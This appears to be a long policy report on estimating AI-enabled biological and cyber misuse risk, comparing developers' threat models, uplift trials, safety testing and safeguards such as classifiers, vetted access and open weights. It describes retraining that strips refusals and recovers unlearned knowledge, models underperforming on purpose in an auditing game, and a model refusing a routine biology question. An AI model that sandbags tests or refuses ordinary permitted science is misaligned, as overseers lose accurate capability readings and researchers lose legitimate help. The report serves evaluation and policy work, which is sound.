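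The chance of success can be broken down further when a task has several steps. If three independent steps have chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the overall chance is their product, 2.5%. Raising one of the easy steps to 0.9 lifts this to 4.5%, while doubling the hardest step to 0.2 lifts it to 5%. The 10-point gain on the hard step helps more than the 40-point gain on an easy one because only proportional changes matter when chances multiply. Easy steps also have less room to improve, so making both of them certain would raise the overall chance to 10%, while making only the hardest one certain would raise it to 25%.

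A test that gives marks for partial progress would rank these two improvements in the opposite order. The average chance of completing a step starts at 37%. It rises to 50% when the easy step improves but only to 40% when the hard one does. This is a good reason to be careful with trials that score plans by the share of steps completed, since the score can rise a lot with little change in the danger.

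Real steps are rarely independent. If half of all people could do both easy steps and the other half could do neither, the chance of completing both would be 50%, not the 25% that multiplication gives. Something like this happened in the Active Site trial, where the same few people tended to succeed at everything. Analysts can reduce the error by estimating the chance of success separately for each kind of attacker and adding up the expected harm.

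### How AI companies describe the attacker

Anthropic has separate threat models for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, largely because it expects different people to pursue them. For known weapons, it is concerned about individuals or groups with fairly modest resources, whom a model might raise from novice to expert level. Its threshold refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For novel weapons, it is concerned about moderately well-resourced programmes, including teams backed by experts. A model would help them roughly as a team of world-class specialists might.

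The company rated its contribution to the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. It thought each step towards using a novel weapon was plausible, but the whole sequence was highly unlikely. It said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons. These ratings focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, and by June the company was less sure of its conclusion about novel weapons for newer models.

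OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a regulated or new biological threat without human help.

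So both companies' thresholds for less skilled attackers describe a partially informed attacker, someone who has some relevant training but would not succeed alone. The English and philosophy graduates who answered biology questions in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial would probably know too little to count as novices under OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI places a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in Tier 1, its lowest tier, unless the model helps them develop something new, presumably because an expert could manage a known threat anyway. However, all five of the biology cases that Anthropic published in September involved trained scientists, and a person can be an expert in one part of a project and a beginner in the next, so neither "novice" nor "expert" describes them well.

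The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from what the model can do. Google identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for one of them. Each level must therefore include an assumption about the attacker's skill, since a more knowledgeable attacker needs less from the model. The April version also added lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that might arise earlier, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but none for cyber misuse.

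The companies also measure risk against different baselines. Suppose expected harm was 200 units a year with the tools of 2021, is 700 with the models people can use today, and would be 750 after a new release. OpenAI defines Tier 2 relative to the tools of 2021, so it would attribute 550 units to AI progress since then. Google considers other public models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, so it might count only the 50 units that the release adds. Anthropic reports both how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

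### From test results to yearly risk

A threshold marks the point at which a company should worry, but it doesn't give the probability of an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, an AI policy research non-profit, tries to estimate that probability for one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti stresses that other scenarios, such as misuse by states, need their own analysis.

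The model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could do the laboratory work, the effect of being caught or stopped, the share of capable people who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. These parameters divide each term of the expected-harm expression into smaller ones that experts can discuss separately.

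Righetti then asked what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. A randomised trial would have to show that AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to do the laboratory work, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. These are the central estimates of who could do the laboratory work:

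| Group | People | Without the AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

In this scenario, the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave lower estimates, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. All these figures assume no additional precautions.

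Most of the increase comes from people with partial expertise. The number of capable people with STEM bachelor's degrees grows from 200,000 to 2.2 million, while the number of capable PhDs only doubles, to 60,000. Righetti also assumes that capable people without a biology PhD become twice as likely to try. Multiplying the central estimates, ignoring the chance of being caught, suggests that people with bachelor's degrees would make about a third of attempts without the AI help and more than two thirds with it. This result depends on the assumed jump from 1% to 11% and is not evidence that such a jump has happened.

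The Active Site trial is the closest thing so far to the test that the first threshold requires. The 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate ran from very roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, so mid-2025 models seem to have fallen short of the threshold's 10 points. However, the tasks were only a partial stand-in, and newer models may do better.

The results are also very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly probability after AI crosses the thresholds runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than 80-fold difference. Better tests of AI models would only partly narrow this range, because some inputs have little to do with AI. For example, nobody can measure how many in a million capable people would try to start an epidemic, and there are few historical cases to base an estimate on. The model is probably more useful for identifying the assumptions experts disagree about than for its final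 number.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The earlier sections provide more evidence for some parts of a threat model than for others. In the table, a recovery test means retraining an unlearned model to see what it regains, and a few-shot test means trying to bring out an ability with a handful of examples.

| Part | Recovery tests | Few-shot tests | Human trials | Misuse records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
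| Actor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing about motives or numbers, because researchers choose the participants | Real users, but only those a company caught and chose to describe |
| Prior knowledge | Whether known facts help recover others, usually with far more facts than an attacker would have | How few examples can be enough, though not whether a partially informed person could write them | Results for people of known background, mostly beginners | Only what investigators can infer from people's requests |
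| Access | What someone who can retrain the model might reach | The same, and sometimes what prompts alone can reach | What people do with a chatbot or agent | Mostly hosted models, because companies can't see private use of open-weight ones |
| Task | Separate facts, not a whole task | Short test problems | Harmless stand-ins for a real task | Real activity, but often only the part done with AI |
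| Safeguards | Whether unlearning removed the knowledge | Whether a hidden ability is easy to restore | How much refusals get in the way, if researchers leave them on | What got through, among the cases someone noticed |
| Chance of success | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | The chance on the stand-in task, with and without AI | Some successes, but no reliable count of attempts |
| Harm | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Some losses from cyberattacks, but very little about biology |

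Of the four kinds of evidence, only human trials can measure uplift directly, because they compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. But they can't measure how many people would try to cause harm. Misuse records come closest to that, but they lack a reliable count of total attempts. If a company reports 20 successful attacks, they might have come from 25 attempts or 25,000.

Some of the gaps are also easier to fill than others. Researchers could run a recovery test with 10 known facts instead of several hundred, or a laboratory trial with people at different levels of training, but they can't learn from an experiment how often real attackers make an attempt.

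### Why a recovery rate is not an uplift figure

The 88% recovery rate from Deeb and Roger's experiment and the 2.53-fold uplift from Anthropic's planning trial measure different things. The recovery rate compares two models after the same retraining, while uplift compares people who have a model with people who don't, so either can be high when the other is low.

In the exam example, retraining might recover 88% of the withheld dates, but a student who already has them all in a textbook gains almost nothing from that. If the developer has filtered the dates out of the training data, retraining recovers none of them. The model can still raise the student's mark by explaining a chapter from the textbook.

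Even when the recovered facts are useful, how much uplift they give depends on how many the task needs and what the user already knows. If a task needs 20 facts and a retrained model gets each one right 88% of the time, independently, it will get all 20 right only about 8% of the time, and on average two or three will be wrong. A newcomer who can't tell which ones are wrong will usually fail, while someone who already knows those two or three facts won't be held back by the errors.

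Anthropic gives three reasons why even good test results are hard to translate into estimates of real-world help. It doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and evaluators have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A recovery test is even further from a real attack because it involves neither a person nor a whole task. Its use is in first deciding whether an attacker could get the knowledge from the weights at all.

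### Why biology and cyber need separate models

OpenAI and Google treat biological and cyber misuse as separate categories, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a threat-model section for each. Anthropic's February report has no threat model for cyber misuse. The same formula for expected harm applies to both, but almost every term in it behaves differently in the two fields.

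One difference is how quickly an attacker can recover from failure. A hacker whose command fails can often try another within seconds, while a failed experiment may waste weeks of work. In the earlier three-step example, five independent tries at the hardest step would raise the chance of completing it from 10% to 41%, and the overall chance from 2.5% to about 10%. A defender may notice the repeated tries, but they usually take much less time and effort on a computer than in a laboratory.

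The attacker's own skill also matters differently in biology and in cyberattacks. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work unless a model can control suitable equipment, but an agent can carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself, as RAND's retest with agents showed on practice challenges. The wording of OpenAI's tiers reflects this difference. Its biology tiers mostly describe the person a model would help. The second cyber tier concerns help for small organisations that want to carry out more attacks. The third includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal, so the skill of the person who sets the goal would matter very little.

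Threats differ even more in how often they are attempted and how much harm they cause. One hypothetical threat has 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of causing one unit of harm. Another has one attempt a century, with a 1% chance of causing a million units. Both have an expected harm of 100 units a year. If the chance of success doubled, a year of good records would make this obvious for the first threat, but the same change in the second could go unnoticed for generations. Cybercrime is closer to the first and biological terrorism to the second, so past incidents are a much better guide to cybercrime.

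Measuring uplift is also harder in biology. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) that uncertain biological data, differences between environments and the role of tacit knowledge all complicate it. Anthropic adds that robust defences are harder to build against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, and that a biological attack may come with few early warnings. A threat model for cyber operations therefore has to account more fully for how defenders respond, including with their own AI, while one for biology has to rely more on proxy measures and expert judgement.

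### Predictions that events could prove wrong

All these estimates cover only harms that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the central limitation of current risk analysis, since analysts can't give a probability to an event that isn't on their list. It also warns against inferring future risks only from past experience. GovAI's model partly has these problems, because it draws on historical cases and covers one scenario chosen in advance.

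Predictions offer another way to test ideas about how an attack might happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, looks at how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first one. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained some of the thinking in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* Casper counted a terrorist attack as major if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion of damage, and described two expectations that people could later check:

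- The harm will come through biology, chemistry or cyber operations.
- The attacker will have used either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

The paper's predictions are specifically about the first cyber, biological or chemical attack. Under that definition, the first expectation could not fail, because a bombing that killed 60 people would not count, even if the attacker had planned it with a chatbot. It would count against the expectation under a broader definition that included conventional weapons. Such a bombing is a real possibility, since the recorded violent plots in which lone attackers used AI have involved conventional weapons.

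The second is more informative, because an attack that relied on a well-protected closed model would contradict it. Testing it requires defining "poor" safeguards before the attack. Otherwise, people could call any closed model poorly safeguarded once an attacker had used it successfully. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attacker used, which may be difficult if it was an open-weight model on a private computer.

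They would also have to decide whether AI had made the attack possible or had merely been used in it. Anthropic notes that the share of the damage due to AI would depend on how much the model helped and what the attacker would have done without it. Both expectations are about how the first major attack will happen, not whether or when, so years without one would neither confirm nor refute them.

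## What do the findings imply for safeguards and safety tests?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before a real attack could show whether anyone's threat model is right. They rely largely on tests, and a test helps only if it measures what the people the threat model describes could get from the AI model.

### Which version of the model to test

Testers can test a model as ordinary users will get it, remove its refusals first, or try hard to bring out everything it can do. The first approach is the least reliable guide to how dangerous the model could be. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it beat the experts.

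Removing a model's refusals corrects that error, but the model may still underperform for other reasons. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, two models kept underperforming even after training to stop refusing, though a single worked example restored each model's performance. A test of dangerous ability should therefore include a serious attempt to draw that ability out, using fine-tuning where possible, since Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning did at least as well as their best prompting attack on nearly every model.

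Testing ordinary behaviour is still the right way to check whether safeguards work. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of tasks in ordinary use, 40% without refusals and 70% after a month of expert elicitation. A developer that publishes the weights should plan for at least 70%, because other people can repeat the elicitation and improve on it. If the developer hosts the model instead, most users may get only the 5% performance, but the other 65 percentage points stay out of reach only while the safeguards hold.

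Tests in which experts try to draw out a model's dangerous knowledge may overstate the risk from less skilled people. OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which a student halfway through a biology degree is unlikely to have. Testing only with novices would understate the risk from experts. Developers could instead give the same test to several teams and state each team's level of skill. If students get nearly as much out of the model as specialists do, the developer can't count on an attacker's inexperience for protection.

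### What a test report should disclose

A finding that a model gave no meaningful help is hard to interpret without knowing who asked and what resources they had.

| What to report | Why it changes the result |
|---|---|
| Skill | Knowledge of the subject and familiarity with AI can each affect how much people get from a model |
| Time | Two days of planning and eight weeks in a laboratory test different things |
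| Tools | RAND's agents solved challenges that had defeated nearly everyone with a chatbot |
| Access | Testers may have only a chat window, or be able to switch off safeguards or retrain the model |
| Comparison group | Novices with AI can outscore experts who have no AI and little time |

The number of testers matters too. If ten people attempt a task with a model and all fail, the true success rate among similar people could be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 100 people all fail, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Readers also need to know the pass mark and whether the developer set it in advance. METR could not learn the thresholds behind OpenAI's judgement of gpt-oss.

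RAND's trial of chatbots in hacking met most of these standards, since RAND reported the participants' skill levels, the control group, the dates and the models. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models provide, and want researchers to agree on standard measures so that results can be compared. Official US guidance is voluntary and less specific. In its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the standards agency NIST asks developers to work out who might misuse a model, measure the risk before release and disclose some information about how they manage it.

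A full account of what worked in a test could help an attacker, so some of it has to stay private. Developers can publish the conditions and results and show the rest to outsiders they trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including understanding how tests go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Although Anthropic still chooses who gets access, this arrangement is a large improvement on METR's review of gpt-oss, when METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days.

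Outsiders with that kind of access could also check whether safeguards are switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters were off for 11 months and that the company downgraded its February verdict on risk. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous users, so the danger may have been small. But even a careful test of how well a classifier works would not have revealed that the filters were off.

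### Testing people with different amounts of expertise

Researchers can use harmless tasks to study how prior knowledge affects uplift. They could recruit beginners, students, people from neighbouring fields and specialists, test what each person knows, and give a randomly chosen half of each group access to a model. Everyone would attempt the same task, such as a routine procedure with common laboratory bacteria or an exercise on a practice network.

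These groups would also differ in age, confidence and experience with AI, so a gap between them might have little to do with knowledge. Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching people the expertise. They could write the history of an invented country, randomly assign participants to learn none, 20 or 60 of its 100 dates, and set a task that needs most of them. Half the people at each level would get help from a model with access to the whole history. If the model consistently helped people at some levels more than others, researchers could attribute the difference to knowledge, because chance would have decided how much each person knew.

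Such trials need many participants. With four groups of 40, as in the rough calculation for RAND's trial, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' gains is about 30 percentage points. Cutting it to 10 points would take about 1,500 participants. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, so one with 1,500 might cost nearly $20 million. Computer tasks are cheaper, and researchers need fewer people if each participant does one task with AI and another without it, as in Basque and colleagues' study.

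The stand-in task also has to be difficult in the same way as the real one. A test using invented history can measure whether knowing some facts helps people get others from a model, but not whether those people could keep cells alive. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, meaning steps where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. A developer would learn more from a harmless task that shares such a bottleneck than from a long list of easy questions.

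### Who each safeguard hinders

Safeguards act on different people, and the costs fall on different people too.

| Safeguard | Hinders most | Hinders least | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | People who can't find or choose the missing material | Specialists with their own sources | Weaker help in the filtered subject |
| Classifiers | Novices who ask openly for known dangerous information | Experts whose requests look like ordinary research | Blocked or weaker answers to harmless questions |
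| Vetted access | People without credentials or an institution | Trained insiders | Paperwork, monitoring and exclusion of independent researchers |
| Staged release of weights | Everyone outside the early groups, for a while | Everyone, once the weights are public | Later access for outside researchers and defenders |
| Screening of DNA orders | People who need to buy material | People who already have it | Delays and extra checks |
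| Faster patching | Attackers who rely on known flaws | Attackers who find new ones | Staff time and interrupted services |

Filtering has mostly lasted longer in open-weight models than other built-in protections, and in biology it hinders a fairly narrow range of legitimate work. A filtered model would lack knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs, but the researcher could give it the relevant papers. In cybersecurity, a thorough filter would probably also make the model worse at ordinary programming, which may be why Moonshot removed so little.

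### Why classifiers struggle with expert work

Classifiers flag many more harmless requests than dangerous ones because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it catches 99 dangerous ones and flags about 100,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic accepted a drawback of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a request triggers one of Fable's safeguards, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average can hide much higher rates among small groups of users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and triggered the safeguard in every one, they would add only two percentage points to the average.

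Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that this cut switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. So most of the earlier switches must have been on questions that Anthropic now thinks Fable can safely answer. The new rules still blocked professional biology and drug development.

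Better rules can stop safeguards from wrongly blocking a question about someone's blood test, but they help much less with expert research. As Constantin points out, developing a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. After its five biology cases, Anthropic concluded that in highly technical areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". That holds whether or not any of the five scientists meant harm, because nobody could tell their intent from their questions.

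A classifier also protects only the service it runs on. The platform that served virologists in one of those cases was using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. One company's strict safeguards may therefore reduce its own contribution to the risk more than they reduce the total risk.

### Vetted access

Information about users can sometimes separate honest ones from dangerous ones when their requests look alike. Anthropic wants filters on the most dangerous content, programmes that check users' identities and workplaces, and enough stored data to detect misuse afterwards.

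Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its staff vetted the users it exempted from its biology classifiers. In August, it was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. By November, it had broadened access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the company's verification programmes.

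OpenAI has several programmes:

- Trusted Access for Cyber has tiers that depend on who the users are, what they need the model for and how many people their work protects. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), users of more permissive models face stricter identity checks, legal undertakings and monitoring.
- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security. The company admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.
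- GPT-Rosalind is a separate model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered it to vetted biodefence developers and US government partners in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for eligible university groups in October.

The terms of OpenAI's biology programme restrict customers to the research described in their approved application. The company can therefore compare a customer's later requests with that application, which a classifier that processes only a single question cannot do.

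Vetting mainly stops people who have no institution to vouch for them. They probably include many partially informed attackers, but they also include honest people. Vetting is weakest against trained insiders. The FBI blamed the 2001 letter attacks on an army researcher, and someone with that job would probably pass most checks today. A state can also vouch for its own scientists.

So the checks have to continue after someone gets access. OpenAI says it can reduce a user's quota, move them to a lower tier or remove their access. A drawback of monitoring is that scientists may have to let a company keep records of their unpublished work. Monitoring also doesn't always keep people out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, the operator was back within days.

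### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a few groups get a model first and others get it later. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes two examples from June 2026. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US government, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI went along with the restriction but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

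Those models were hosted, and a company can reverse a stage that goes badly. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a cautious developer could first host the model for some months, then share the weights with vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up.

The delay's value depends on how defenders use it. If early access lets them fix half of the remaining software flaws each month, an attacker who gets the model after three months will find only an eighth of them left. Vaccines and stronger public health systems take much longer, so the same three months help less in biology. Other developers also limit the delay. AISI put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber tasks, so a developer that held back its weights for a year might find that a rival had already published a similar model.

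Restricting access may also slow copying. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of secretly training models on Claude's answers, and it warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to such copies. It had detected these campaigns only against publicly available models, and none against Mythos 5. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial reason to object, but a model that few people can use is harder to copy this way.

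### Controls outside the model

Some protections work whether or not an attacker uses an AI model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening hinders people who need to buy material, probably including most novices and many people with partial training. It does little to stop a laboratory that already has samples, and it delays legitimate laboratories when a harmless order resembles a dangerous one.

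Such a control is valuable because better advice from a model doesn't remove it. In the earlier three-step example, making both easy steps certain raised the overall chance of success from 2.5% to 10%. If screening also cut the chance of completing the hardest step from 0.1 to 0.02, the overall chance would be 2%, lower than the 2.5% without AI.

In cybersecurity, repairing known flaws sooner has a similar effect. It hinders attacks that rely on old flaws, the kind that agents have made easiest for people with little skill. Aguirre and colleagues urge security teams to keep patching and to expect attackers to persist for longer. Patching takes staff time and interrupts services, which is hardest for small organisations. OpenAI notes that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run advanced cyber models themselves, and it plans to reach them through security companies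 and other intermediaries. If vetted access served only large companies, these smaller organisations would face attackers with capable agents but have none themselves.

### The case for open weights

Much of the burden of vetting and classifiers falls on honest people, and open-weight models spare them a good deal of it. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer it on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded the best of their answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question graded by its author isn't enough to rank the models, but the refusal still hindered ordinary science.

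Defenders have their own reasons to want the weights. They can run the model on their own computers without telling another company about flaws they haven't fixed, and nobody can cut off their access. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launching them, to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. A European hospital with a downloaded model would have kept its access. OpenAI partly agrees, arguing that attackers won't wait and that confining strong cyber tools to a few partners would be a mistake, but its solution is wider vetted access to hosted models.

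Attackers get the same open weights as defenders, with no classifier to block their requests and no company monitoring for misuse. Open weights help defence on balance only if defenders use them faster or better than attackers do, and no trial has measured whether they do.

Open weights have also made much of the research on hidden knowledge possible. Deeb and Roger needed to retrain Llama 3 to discover that unlearning had left most of the facts in place, and Che and colleagues compared dozens of altered models. A company can give outsiders similar access privately, as Anthropic is starting to do with METR, but only a few organisations chosen by the company get it. However, most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the needs of research are a strong argument for publishing some weights but a weaker one for publishing those of every new, more capable model.

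According to the marginal risk argument, withholding a model achieves little and deprives honest users if people can already download a similar one. This is reasonable for a single release, provided the developer has tried as hard to elicit the older model's abilities as the new one's. But it doesn't account for how small increases in risk add up over many releases. The argument is also weakest for a developer about to release the most capable open-weight model yet, because people can't already download an equally capable one.

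There seems to be a fairly good case for wide access in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities and defenders can often repair a system within days. In biology, defences take far longer to build and one successful attack could kill a great many people, so an irreversible release needs stronger evidence. A developer could publish a general model with the hazardous biology filtered out and leave specialist work to vetted users of hosted models. Nobody has yet shown that such a filter would work in a model with trillions of weights. If it did, most people would barely notice, and it would mainly affect biologists who couldn't pass the vetting.
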